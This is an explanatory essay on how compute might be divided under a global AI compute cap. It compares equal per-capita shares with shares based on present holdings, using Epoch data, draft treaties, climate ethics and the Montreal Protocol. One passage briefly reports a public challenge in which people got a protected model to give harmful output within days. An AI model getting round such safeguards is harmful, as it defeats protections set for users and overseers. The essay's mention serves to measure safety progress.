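# Who is entitled to compute under a global AI cap: equal shares or returns to investment

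## What would a global cap on AI compute divide, and who holds that compute now?

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most of it comes from specialised chips that a few companies design and a handful of factories make. Large datacenters each house tens of thousands of them. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, depends on very large numbers of these chips, which are expensive and, in large numbers, hard to hide. Several groups have therefore proposed that states control dangerous AI development by controlling compute. One option is an aggregate cap, an agreed limit on the world's total AI compute, but no such cap is in force.

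States that adopted a global cap on AI compute would have to decide who may use the limited amount. One option is to give every person, or every state in proportion to its population, an equal share, as many philosophers have proposed for the atmosphere's capacity to absorb carbon dioxide. Another is to leave the compute with the states and firms that paid for the chip factories and datacenters. These options would distribute compute very differently, because most of the world's AI chips are in one country with about 4% of the world's people. The size of the difference depends partly on what the cap measures and on how the parties decide which compute belongs to whom.

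### Measuring compute

The word covers three quantities. A stock of compute is a number of chips. Use over time is that stock multiplied by the hours it runs. The compute of a single training run is the number of arithmetic operations that go into producing one model, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). Multiplication links the three:

FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds

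AI chips differ greatly in speed, so counting them is a poor way to measure how much compute someone holds. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, instead uses the H100-equivalent (H100e). Epoch divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

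The H100e measures theoretical speed, and Epoch AI warns that real performance can differ. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity in 8-bit operations had grown 2.6-fold. On those figures, the average H100e could run nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. A long-term cap written in H100e would therefore fix the number of units but let each unit become more useful.

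### What the proposals would limit

A ceiling on the size of training runs applies equally to every developer and doesn't limit how much compute each may own. An aggregate cap limits the total amount of compute, so whoever sets it also has to decide who gets a share.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed draft treaty in this field, would cap the compute used in any single training run. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants superintelligence postponed until someone knows how to build it safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. By the draft's figures, the open model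 DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about four times the upper limit. To make the limits verifiable, the coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones and forbid any cluster more powerful than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025.

Such a ceiling on each training run does little to determine how much compute an owner can use in total. An H100 performs at most about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second. At half that speed, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. At the same speed, a stock of 40 million H100e could complete about 3,500 runs of that size every day. The owner of the larger stock could therefore train far more models and run far more copies of them under the same ceiling.

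None of these rules gives a state or a firm a share of the world's compute. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found caps on chip production in two of them, the Institute's draft and a 2025 proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues. A production cap limits how fast the world's stock of chips can grow, which raises the question of who gets the chips that factories may still make.

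Koopmanschap and Barten sort the measures in the eight proposals into 34 kinds, from satellite surveillance to remote kill-switches, and none is a rule for dividing a total. This is only weak evidence that the proposals lack such a rule, because the taxonomy covers verification and enforcement and sets aside the commitments themselves. Some of the proposals do set a threshold, which a treaty could express as total operations, operations per second or a measure that also weights the precision of the arithmetic. Satellites reliably find facilities of about 10,000 H100e and upward but may miss smaller ones, so enforcing a limit of 16 H100e would depend on sales records, inspectors and informants. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect that dangerous capabilities may need less compute over time. If they are right, a cap would have to shrink to stay effective, and the parties would divide a smaller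 total at each revision.

Plan A, which forecasters at the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, comes closer to joint management of the whole stock. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a summary by a blogger who contributed some of the plan's text, describes how it would work. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate existing ones (the project thinks they could find 98.5%) and move nearly all of them into datacenters that each side may audit. Existing companies would continue training models there, under a ceiling on capabilities that both governments raise at the same rate and time. Chip factories would ship only to licensed customers. The summary leaves open how many chips each country's licensed customers may have, though it promises a citizen's dividend and, for other countries, a share in the benefits.

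The quantity of compute still matters under equal ceilings on capability, as an example in the summary shows. If AI made the American economy grow by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the ratio of American to Chinese output would rise about ninefold in ten years, and the American economy could crush its rival. Plan A would address this by confining such growth to economic zones that all parties monitor. Another remedy would be to divide the chips.

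A treaty that counts, locates and monitors chips but does not set shares still affects how compute is distributed, because it leaves the chips with whoever has them on the day it enters into force.

### Who holds compute now

The best public figures come from Epoch's work on customs records and domestic chip production. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page reports that 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026), covering the same release in October 2026 in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, adds that the American share of newly acquired compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, and that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, regardless of speed. The gap between 18% and 10% reflects China's reliance on weaker chips, which the article attributes in part to export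 controls. The article's two figures deserve a little less confidence than Epoch's own, since it wrongly describes Epoch as part of the University of Washington.

These percentages count chips by the country where they arrived, but chips can also be counted by owner. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This is close to the 72% for the United States only by coincidence, since it includes chips the five companies own in other countries and excludes those owned by other American firms, such as CoreWeave and SpaceX. With those firms included, the American share by ownership must be higher than 71%. A treaty would have to choose between the two methods, because a datacenter that Microsoft owned in Malaysia would count towards Malaysia's holdings under the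 first and America's under the second.

The choice of method matters even more for China. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch's ownership data, attribute to China 1.12 million of 20.2 million chips worldwide (the unit appears to be H100e), or about 5.5%. Those data exclude smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median would bring China's share to nearly 9%, but whether a state can claim a quota based on smuggled chips would be an awkward question for negotiators. These figures also exclude the compute that Chinese customers rent in datacenters abroad, which Epoch AI notes American rules generally permit.

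Renting separates owners from users in the United States too. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* database lists it under the companies they rent from, chiefly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave for OpenAI and Amazon and Google for Anthropic. Some datacenters belong partly to outside investors through joint ventures, and others serve as collateral for loans. Those who paid for them can therefore include investors and lenders as well as the owners of record.

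### Chips, permits and income

Under a cap, a chip's owner would also need a permit to run a given amount of compute. Permits would be valuable because they would be scarce, and their holders could earn income by selling them or by charging more for the computing they allow. A person, firm or state could therefore own three things: the chips, the permits to run them and the income from the permits.

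Singapore already separates cars, the permits to own them, and the revenue from those permits. The government limits the number of vehicles, requires buyers to have a certificate as well as a car, and keeps the money from auctioning the certificates. People there don't generally see the auction as confiscating anyone's car.

Much of the dispute about a compute cap is over whether a given argument justifies a claim to the chips, to permission to run them, or to the extra income the cap creates. If Amazon bought its chips lawfully and at full price, that is a strong reason for it to keep them. That reason does not by itself show that Amazon may run all of them under a treaty that limits running, because governments regularly restrict what people may do with things they own. Nor does it show that Amazon should keep the extra income that arises once its competitors can no longer add capacity,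 since the treaty created that income and Amazon's spending did not. Similarly, if the people of the world have equal rights in the capped amount, it does not follow that any of them owns part of a datacenter in Virginia. They could have equal permits, or equal shares of the money from permits, while every chip stayed where it is.

A treaty could also give the permit to someone other than the chip's owner. For the chips that Anthropic rents from Amazon, the permit could go to Amazon, Anthropic, the country where the data center stands, or a country that has no chips.

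### A worked case

An illustrative cap of 40 million H100e would be close to the amount of compute that exists, though no proposal contains that figure. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports an Epoch count from July 2026 of more than 60 very large datacenters with a combined 12 million H100e, roughly 27% of the compute deployed worldwide. That implies a world stock of about 44 million, but the estimate is loose because some of the 60 were still under construction. Recent growth rates give a similar total. Koopmanschap and Barten's paper gives a stock of 20.2 million through 2025. According to Epoch AI, the stock tripled that year, and quarterly additions have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that pace held, the total passed 40 million around September 2026 and will end the year somewhat above 50 million. A cap of 40 million would then require owners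 to switch some chips off, and the number of chips affected would rise with each month of negotiation.

The table divides the 40 million in two ways, by share of compute acquired since 2022 (a stand-in for present holdings) and by share of world population.

| | Share of compute | Quota by present holdings | Share of population | Quota by population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 28.8 million H100e | 4.2% | 1.7 million H100e |
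| China | 10% | 4.0 million H100e | 17.2% | 6.9 million H100e |
| Everyone else | 18% | 7.2 million H100e | 78.6% | 31.4 million H100e |

If quotas followed present holdings, the United States would have one H100e for every 12 of its people, China one for about 350, and the rest of the world one for about 900. An equal division by population would give every country one for about 205 people, which would cut the American quota to a seventeenth of its size. Epoch AI reports that shipments of Google's TPU chips came to 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than the United States would be allowed in total under that division.

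China's position depends more on how the treaty counts compute than the table suggests. In H100e, equal division would raise China's quota from 4.0 million to 6.9 million. If the treaty counted chips instead, China's present 18% would entitle it to 7.2 million units, slightly more than it would get from equal division. If the treaty counted by ownership and left out smuggled chips, China's present quota would be only about 2.2 million. Negotiators who had agreed to respect present holdings would still have to agree on what those holdings are. The base period matters too. Using the American share from early 2026 (78%) instead of the share since 2022 (72%) would raise the American quota by 2.4 million H100e, again more than the country's entire share by population.

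If the parties divided the permits by population but left the chips with their current owners, American owners would have 28.8 million H100e of hardware and permits for only 1.7 million. China would have 2.9 million spare permits, and all other countries together would have 24.2 million. If the treaty forbade trade in permits, 27.1 million H100e in the United States would have to stand idle or move abroad. If it allowed trade, American firms could buy the missing permits and keep all their chips running where they are. At an illustrative price of $1,000 a year per H100e, they would pay the rest of the world $27.1 billion a year.

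## Is capped compute a commons like the atmosphere, or something the treaty creates?

American firms would owe the rest of the world $27.1 billion a year only if people elsewhere had a claim to part of the capped amount. In climate ethics, arguments for such a claim usually begin with the idea that the atmosphere is a commons. A compute cap limits the running of chips, and running them may use up something that nobody made, even though the chips themselves seem a poor candidate for a commons because companies make and sell them.

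### Rivalry and excludability

Economists call a good rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others, and excludable if whoever holds it can keep others from using it. The philosopher Bovens (2011), in *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights*, applies both tests to land, a fishing lake and the atmosphere. Land is rival and, with barbed wire, excludable, which makes it a "private good". The fish in a lake are rival too, but no fisher can stop another from launching a boat. The atmosphere is like the lake, because industry in Pittsburgh uses up some of the world's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases and can't prevent anyone else from doing the same. Economists call such goods common-pool resources. Mathie (2022), in *Must a Just Distribution of Emissions Shares Respect Territorial Claims*, calls a common-pool resource a global commons when every human being could draw on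 it.

These labels do not determine who should own a good. As Bovens points out, calling land a private good does not mean that anyone should own it privately.

AI chips are like land. A chip that is busy with one customer's work can't do another's at the same time, and its owner can keep others from using it by locking the datacenter or closing their accounts. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, count this excludability among the main reasons governments can regulate AI through compute. Data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to control, because people can copy them without depriving anyone of the original. Excludability makes a compute cap enforceable, but it also makes chips unlike the atmosphere.

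Permits are rival by design, since the total is fixed and a permit one firm holds is unavailable to everyone else. They are excludable only as far as inspectors can find and stop people who run chips without them.

| | Does one party's use leave less for others? | Can a holder keep others out? |
|---|---|---|
| Farmland | Yes | Yes, with fences and courts |
| Fish in a shared lake | Yes | No, unless some authority licenses boats |
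| The atmosphere's absorptive capacity | Yes, once the world sets a limit on warming | No |
| AI chips | Yes | Yes |
| Trained models and algorithms | No | Only while they stay secret |
| Permits under a compute cap | Yes, because the total is fixed | Yes, if inspection works |

### The safe-capacity argument

Chips are not a commons in the economist's sense. Neither is a coal-fired power station, but that does not stop the atmosphere from being one, because what people share is the capacity to absorb the power station's emissions. The counterpart for AI would be the amount of frontier AI activity that the world can bear at an acceptable risk, or safe capacity for short. Mathie reduces the climate argument to two premises: emitting uses up absorptive capacity, and everyone has an equal right to that capacity. A version for compute needs a few more steps:

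1. Above some level of frontier AI activity, the risk of catastrophe becomes unacceptable. Safe capacity is the activity that fits below that level.
2. Running frontier compute uses up safe capacity, so one party's use leaves less for everyone else.
3. Nobody made the safe capacity.
4. Everyone would bear the consequences of exceeding it.
5. A scarce thing that nobody made, and whose overuse endangers everyone, belongs to everyone in common.
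6. A permit under the cap is permission to use part of the safe capacity.
7. Therefore the permits belong to everyone in common, whoever owns the chips.

The conclusion stops short of equal shares, which need an argument of their own.

AI developers would compete for safe capacity once the world had decided to avoid a catastrophe, even though one training run does not physically prevent another. Emitters compete in the same way, since emissions do not physically prevent other emissions either. As Bovens explains, the harm from emissions falls on third parties, such as the inhabitants of Tuvalu, whose islands would flood, and emitters compete only because the world wants to avoid that harm. With AI, the third parties include everyone. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, takes the most important risks to fall on all of humanity, not only on the states that develop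 the technology.

The second premise, that running compute uses up safe capacity, is weaker than its climate counterpart. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage regardless of who emits it or why. An H100e running a hospital's transcription software adds almost nothing to the risk of catastrophe, whereas a single training run might cause one even if every other chip were idle. The limits that Scher and colleagues propose for individual runs suit that kind of danger better than an aggregate cap does. The premise is more plausible for dangers that grow with total activity, such as large numbers of AI agents speeding up AI research.

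### A limit that people set and can move

A more serious objection to the claim that nobody made the safe capacity is that work can change how much AI activity is safe, by changing what people know and what they can check.

Finke expects the parties to an agreement to raise its compute limit in steps as they become better prepared, and compares several conditions for raising it. For example, the parties might wait for AI systems with mathematical proofs of safety, or for a capable model that resists every attempt to make it produce harmful output. Such progress is hard to measure. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent a combined 3,000 hours on a protected system, and no single tester got harmful output in all ten test cases. When the challenge opened to the public, several people did so within five days. Finke recommends an initial period of five years, during which a new organisation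 would propose conditions for relaxing the limit and the parties would try to agree on them.

Algorithmic research can also shrink the amount of compute that is safe to allow, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued advances in AI algorithms and estimated how many could still have been made under various compute limits. It found that caps alone are unlikely to slow such progress dramatically, and that even doubling a cap would change the result only slightly. Astral Codex Ten raises the prospect that academic-grade hardware could one day train systems that now need datacenters the size of cities. Inspectors would struggle to count such hardware, so how much compute a treaty could safely allow depends on verification as well as on the models.

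Experts also disagree widely about where the limit lies today. In Koopmanschap and Barten's list, four proposals name a strict limit on a single training run. One sets it at 10^24 FLOP, another at 10^25 and the other two at 10^27, a thousand times the lowest. Scher and colleagues, who chose the lowest limit, acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous and give this as a reason for caution.

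As with capped compute, people choose the limit on carbon emissions and can move it. *Climate Change, Distributive Justice, and “Pre-Institutional” Limits on Resource Appropriation* (Hickey 2023) describes the Earth's absorptive capacity as scarce only relative to a standard of safety. A standard of 2°C of warming leaves a larger budget than one of 1.5°C. *Historical Use of the Climate Sink* (Blomfield 2016) notes that there may be no clear threshold at which harm begins, and that deforestation reduces the capacity itself. Mathie mentions technologies that could enlarge it by removing carbon dioxide from the air.

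Carbon budgets still have a firmer scientific basis than compute caps. Once governments have chosen a temperature limit, scientists can estimate how much carbon dioxide it allows, and with what margin of error. No comparable science converts an acceptable probability of catastrophe into a number of H100e. Oceans, soils and forests also absorb carbon dioxide whether or not anyone studies them, whereas people have to develop reliable training methods, secure datacenters and defences against engineered viruses. A forest needs far less human help to absorb carbon than a datacenter needs to be safe, even if natural resources are also cultural creations, as the philosopher Menno Kamminga holds.

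The third premise is therefore only partly true. Some AI activity would be safe without any precautions, and nobody created that part of the safe capacity. The rest exists because of safety work, and those who did the work might claim a larger share. Blomfield raises a similar difficulty for equal emission rights, since some countries have done far more than others to preserve the forests that absorb carbon. Mathie considers five grounds for such territorial claims, including improvement, and thinks none is strong enough to require unequal emission rights. If improvement did justify larger shares of compute, it would favour safety researchers, inspectors and whoever paid them. It would not favour people merely for owning many chips, since that does not by itself enlarge the safe capacity.

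The fourth premise still holds, because people everywhere face the risk no matter who developed the means of containing it. But it may support a different claim. People in Tuvalu need their islands to stay above water, and an equal right to emit would not give them that. Similarly, someone who faces a risk from AI has grounds to demand a low cap and a say in setting it. That person needs a further reason to claim a permit as well, such as a need for what compute can provide.

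### If states create the permits

On the opposing view, states create permits to run compute by agreeing to a cap, much as they create rights to radio frequencies and satellite orbits. The permits are not shares of something that existed before the treaty, when anyone with chips could run them without a permit. States may hand out the permits on whatever terms they agree.

Present holders might welcome this view, since it removes humanity's claim. But it also weakens their own, because if the scarcity begins with the treaty, nobody can have earned a permit before it. Until then, Microsoft was free to run its chips, and everyone else was free to buy more chips and compete. A permit under a cap is worth more than that freedom because other firms and states have agreed to stop building.

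Owners can reply that the treaty takes away their freedom to run chips they have already bought, and that a permit merely gives it back. This complaint is fair, and it may justify compensation or time to adjust. But at most it supports permission to keep running the existing chips, not a permanent share of the total that owners could sell or use for new chips once the old ones wore out.

Owners could also appeal to past use. Bovens argues that emitters who used the atmosphere when there was plenty of capacity have some claim to continue after the world closes it to new users. A firm can't combine that argument with the view that states create the permits, because the argument assumes that a common resource existed before the treaty. A firm that relied on it would also accept much of the safe-capacity argument, along with the condition that earlier users left enough for others.

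None of this shows that quotas should be equal. The view that states create the permits together is compatible with any division they can agree on. But it does mean that even a state with no chips contributes, because it gives up the option of building its own.

### How the Montreal Protocol divided a manufactured good

The closest precedent is the 1987 *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, under which states limited manufactured chemicals such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Companies made and sold these chemicals, as they do chips, while the harm from overuse fell on everyone. The treaty weights each chemical by its power to destroy ozone, much as the H100e weights chips by their speed. The parties can revise the weights.

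The Montreal Protocol based developed countries' quotas on past use. A country's consumption of CFCs, meaning its production plus imports minus exports, could not exceed its 1986 level. That limit fell to a quarter of the 1986 level in 1994 and to zero in 1996. Producers could at first exceed their 1986 output by up to 10%, partly to supply developing countries. Some countries could also add the output of unfinished factories to their 1986 figure if they had begun or ordered the factories before the treaty was signed on 16 September 1987, completed them by the end of 1990, and kept their consumption at or below 0.5 kilograms per person. Negotiators of a compute cap would also have to decide whether to count half-built datacenters. The protocol also lets countries transfer production quotas to one another if their combined output stays within their combined limits.

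Developing countries follow separate rules under *Article 5* of the Montreal Protocol. A developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs and halons (chemicals used in fire extinguishers) per person could delay compliance by ten years. Until then, its consumption could grow to at most 0.3 kilograms per person. Its baseline was the lower of 0.3 kilograms per person and its average consumption in 1995–1997, so the baseline could include about a decade of growth that developed countries could not count.

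The parties kept the pattern of later baselines and deadlines when they limited two groups of replacement chemicals, hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). The table gives the main rules for consumption; some countries have different baselines and dates for HFCs.

| | Baseline, developed countries | Final limit | Baseline, developing countries | Final limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
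| CFCs | 1986 | Zero from 1996 | 1995–1997 average, or 0.3 kg per person if lower | Zero from 2010 |
| HCFCs | 1989, plus 2.8% of that year's CFC consumption | Zero from 2020, with small exceptions | 2009–2010 average | Zero from 2030, with small exceptions |
| HFCs | 2011–2013 average, plus 15% of HCFC baseline | 15% of baseline from 2036 | 2020–2022 average, plus 65% of HCFC baseline | 20% of baseline from 2045 |

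This mixture of grandfathering and allowances for latecomers would be harder to apply to compute. CFC quotas fell to zero, so the unequal baselines mattered for only a few years. If a compute cap stayed at 40 million H100e, quotas based on present holdings would leave the United States with 72% of it indefinitely. The Montreal Protocol also set no fixed world total, so a developing country could use more without any other country having to use less. Under an aggregate cap, another country would have to use less. In the worked case, if the United States kept its 28.8 million H100e and every other country grew to its equal share of one H100e per 205 people, the total would reach 67.1 million, 27.1 million above the cap.

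Latecomers might gain more easily if the cap rose, because each increase would create permits that nobody had held before. Finke expects a limit on AI to loosen as preparedness improves, whereas the limits on ozone-depleting chemicals tightened over time. If the parties raised the cap by about two-thirds, to 67.1 million H100e, and gave the whole increase to countries other than the United States, those countries would have one H100e for every 205 people and American owners would keep all their permits.

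Who got the increase would depend on which countries could vote. When the parties to the Montreal Protocol cannot reach consensus on adjusting its limits, a change needs two-thirds of the votes, including majorities of both the developing countries and the other parties. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, an executive council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as the only initial members.

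## Does everyone have a claim to an equal share?

Common ownership of the safe capacity would not by itself entitle everyone to the same amount of it. A family can own a car together even if some members drive it much more than others. Equal shares need a further argument, and one comes from climate politics. In *Global warming in an unequal world*, Agarwal and Narain (1991) called making developing countries share the blame for climate change "environmental colonialism". The two Indian environmentalists regarded the Earth's capacity to absorb carbon dioxide and methane as a global commons, and they proposed a worldwide system of tradable permits to control its use.

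In *One World*, the philosopher Peter Singer (2002) divided roughly the total emissions that the Kyoto Protocol would have allowed equally among the world's people, then compared each country's emissions with its share. The United States was using five times its share, China about 75% and India about 35%. Compute is distributed less equally than emissions were. In the worked case, the United States holds 17 times its per-capita share, China 58% of its share and the rest of the world 23%.

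### Three grounds for equal shares

Some defenders of equal shares argue that everyone owns the atmosphere, so each person can claim a part of it. In *Common atmospheric ownership and equal emissions entitlements*, Moellendorf (2011) finds that common ownership follows plausibly from two versions of Lockean liberalism, a tradition built on individual rights to acquire property. Egalitarian liberalism is compatible with common ownership but gives it weaker support.

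Even if everyone owns a resource in common, that doesn't settle how to divide it. The owners of a shared well might let each household draw what it needs, or require everyone's consent to each new use. Blomfield raises countries' claims to their own forests, which further complicate the division of the atmosphere. Safety work similarly complicates the division of compute.

Singer takes equal shares of the atmosphere as the fair starting point because nobody owned or created it, and he sees no particular reason why one person should have a greater claim to it than another. If ten strangers in a lifeboat find a barrel of water that none of them brought, each can ask for a tenth, and anyone who wants more has to give a reason. If one of them had brought the barrel, the other nine would need a different argument for equal shares.

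Singer's premise fails for chips because somebody supplied them. It fits permits better, since no firm created them by building a datacenter. Equal division is therefore a reasonable presumption for permits, but it should be set aside if the builders' work, spending or reliance on the old rules gives them a better claim to the permits as well as to the hardware.

A third argument appeals to people's equal moral status. Posner and Sunstein (2009) reject per-capita permits in *Should Greenhouse Gas Permits Be Allocated on a Per Capita Basis?*, but describe the underlying idea as the same entitlement for each person regardless of place of birth. The Global Commons Institute, a British campaign group, applied similar reasoning to climate damage. It objected to dollar estimates because they made harm to people in poor countries count for less.

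The political theorist Steve Vanderheiden developed this idea in *Atmospheric Justice* (2008), which Caney examines at length in *Just Emissions* (2012). Vanderheiden argues that no country deserves the natural resources it happens to have, so a fair agreement among states would share them equally. Some people object that states own whatever lies within their borders. Vanderheiden replies that the atmosphere lies outside all borders, so it should be shared equally even if oil and copper are not. He would first allow everyone the emissions they need for subsistence, then divide the rest equally.

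Datacenters lie within borders, and chips are not natural resources, so this argument applies to compute only through the safe capacity. The broader point about place of birth still applies, since a child born in Lagos has done nothing to deserve worse prospects than a child born in Virginia. That is a reason to care about the children's overall prospects, but it may not require that they have the same amount of compute.

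### Moving to equal shares over time

A switch to equal shares need not be immediate. GCI proposed a gradual route for emissions in the early 1990s, under the name contraction and convergence. The world's total shrinks to a safe level while national shares move from present use towards equality per person. For a compute cap, the convergence part would be:

quota share = (1 − w) × share of present holdings + w × share of world population

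The weight w rises from 0, where quotas are proportional to present holdings, to 1, where they are proportional to population. Each quota is the weighted share multiplied by the cap. The table shows the quotas for the worked case in millions of H100e.

| w | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.8 | 4.0 | 7.2 |
| 0.25 | 22.0 | 4.7 | 13.3 |
| 0.5 | 15.2 | 5.4 | 19.3 |
| 0.75 | 8.5 | 6.2 | 25.4 |
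| 1 | 1.7 | 6.9 | 31.4 |

Halfway through, the United States would still have nine times its per-capita share. China's quota would overtake the American one when w reached about 0.83, and American negotiators would probably fight hardest over that date.

Chips wear out faster than power stations, which makes convergence easier. If w rose evenly over ten years, the American quota would fall by 2.7 million H100e a year. If chips lasted five years and the initial stock were evenly spread in age, ordinary retirement would cover the entire decline, and no owner would have to switch off a working chip. The real stock is much younger, since it tripled in 2025 alone, so the early years would be harder than the later ones.

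Critics of contraction and convergence worried that governments would encourage population growth to get larger quotas. GCI responded by letting negotiators choose a year after which population growth would no longer increase a country's quota. Under a compute cap, governments would have little incentive to do this, because at the illustrative permit price of $1,000 a year per H100e, each additional person would bring a country only about $5 a year.

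The gradual route sets how fast to reach equality, but it rests on the assumption that equality per person is the right goal, which several of its critics doubt.

### Why divide this good by itself?

Caney favours global equality but rejects equal emission rights. On his view, egalitarians care about the total package of goods each person has, so someone with few permits and more of everything else may have no complaint. Caney uses "the method of isolation" to mean giving one good its own rule of division, and "the method of integration" to mean dividing it in light of everything else that justice requires.

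Common ownership gives little support to dividing the atmosphere in isolation from other resources, because the atmosphere is one commons among many. Caney's list includes seabed minerals, ocean fish, satellite orbits and the radio spectrum. Joint owners of all these resources would have a claim to an equal share of the combined value, and could fairly take more of one resource and less of another.

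The objection applies just as strongly to compute. Norway has a sovereign wealth fund worth more than $300,000 for each of its about 5.6 million people, while Malawi is among the poorest countries in the world. Equal division would give both countries the same quota per person. If the permits were tradable, both governments would in effect be receiving money, and few egalitarians would give Norway as much money per person as Malawi. Caney notes that when permits can be traded, there is no reason to divide them by a different principle from the one that should govern money in general.

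Some goods, such as votes, should be divided equally whatever else people have. No democracy would give a citizen half a vote and make up the difference in cash. Caney argues that this is because a vote expresses a person's equal standing as a citizen, and sees nothing comparable in a right to emit. Compute may be closer to a vote than emissions are. If states needed frontier AI to defend themselves, a state without any might depend on the goodwill of those that had it, and cash would not restore its standing. That danger is a stronger reason for a guaranteed minimum, or for a say in setting the cap, than for equal amounts.

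A more practical defence of isolation is that negotiators can divide only the goods under negotiation. *Sharing the Emission Budget*, an article on dividing a carbon budget among states, takes this approach because such problems arise in politics one good at a time. Caney replies that negotiators who control only permits can still take poverty into account by giving poor countries extra permits to sell. A narrow agenda also does not always make agreement easier. Caney cites Richard Benedick's account of the ozone negotiations, in which the parties could agree only because they linked limits on chemicals to technology transfer, financial help and the threat of trade restrictions.

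Equal shares of a single good still have the practical advantage of requiring only a population figure for each country, whereas adjusting shares for poverty, health and past injustice requires agreement on how to measure each.

### Helping the poor, and paying governments

Posner and Sunstein argue that per-capita permits balance welfare, fairness and feasibility poorly, and that insisting on them might make a climate treaty impossible. In the worked case, equal division would help the poorest less than targeted payments would. Each of the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty would have permits worth about $5 a year, the same as everyone else. If the $27.1 billion that American firms would pay each year went only to those in extreme poverty, each would get about $39.

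Defenders of equal shares can reply that a right is more secure than aid, which donors can cut. Middle-income countries would also have little reason to join a scheme that paid only the poorest. The feasibility problem is harder to answer, because the cap could not work without the country that would lose most from equal division.

Trading would reduce the loss, since American firms could buy permits. A questioner objected that it would be catastrophic if India's emissions rose to its full per-capita share. Singer answered that India could sell its spare permits, which would give it a reason to keep emissions low.

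Most per-capita schemes give permits to states, so the money from them might never reach the people they were meant for. *Justice and Climate Change*, from the Harvard Project on Climate Agreements, for example, describes allocating permits to nations by population. Caney distinguishes those who hold a right on their own account from those who hold it only to protect someone else's. If people are the basic holders, a government is only their trustee, and some governments are bad trustees. They might sell their permits and keep the proceeds, or use their compute to watch their citizens.

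*Sharing the Emission Budget* argues that states are the proper recipients because a country's emissions reflect policies and values that its whole society produces. That is a better reason for holding a state responsible for emissions than for letting it hold its people's benefits. The problem also arises in rich countries. The United States could give its entire 1.7 million H100e to one company, and under the treaty that would still count as an equal share for every American.

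### Few people can use raw compute

Much of the appeal of equal emission rights comes from people's need to heat their homes, cook and grow food. But Caney points out that needs differ, since some people live in colder places or depend on medical equipment. People also need energy rather than emissions themselves, so solar panels could replace some of the permits.

Compute has no such direct tie to subsistence. An equal share comes to about seven minutes a day on one H100e, and few people could do anything with it. People might still benefit a great deal from a diagnosis, a translation or a lesson that someone else's compute produced. These results are easy to send abroad, so a clinic in Malawi can use a model that runs in Virginia.

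Equal shares of compute would also benefit some people more than others. Sahebi and Formosa (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice*, use the capabilities approach, which judges justice by what people are able to do and be, partly because people differ in how well they can turn resources into well-being. These differences are large for compute. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) report in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that about a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, and that only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023.

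Equal physical shares, unlike equal emission rights, would multiply the number of governments able to cause a catastrophe, even though the cap is meant to reduce catastrophic risk. About 60 countries, including North Korea, have more than 20 million people, and each would get roughly 100,000 H100e or more. Running at half speed, 100,000 H100e could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP, the highest strict limit in the existing proposals, in under four months. Dennis and colleagues warn that spreading the means of AI development could help malicious actors carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Keeping all large clusters in monitored datacenters would reduce the danger, but it would also take away much of the independence that owning chips is supposed to bring.

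### Chips, permits, access or money

An equal share could be something other than hardware. Dennis and colleagues compare sharing the resources for developing AI with sharing access to finished systems or the financial proceeds. A cap adds another option, tradable permits.

| Form of the share | What makes it useful | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Power, datacenters and engineers | Puts frontier capacity in more hands |
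| Tradable permits | A market with willing buyers | Governments may keep the proceeds |
| Access to models | Internet, devices and suitable languages | The provider can cut it off |
| Money | A way to pay people | May not buy compute if owners refuse to sell |

Chips are of limited use without people who can work with them, and such people often leave poor countries. Dennis and colleagues cite a report which found that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there in 2022. Donated cloud computing would spare poor countries the cost of hardware, and donors could adjust the amount as needs changed. But donors could also withdraw it, which would let them put pressure on the recipients.

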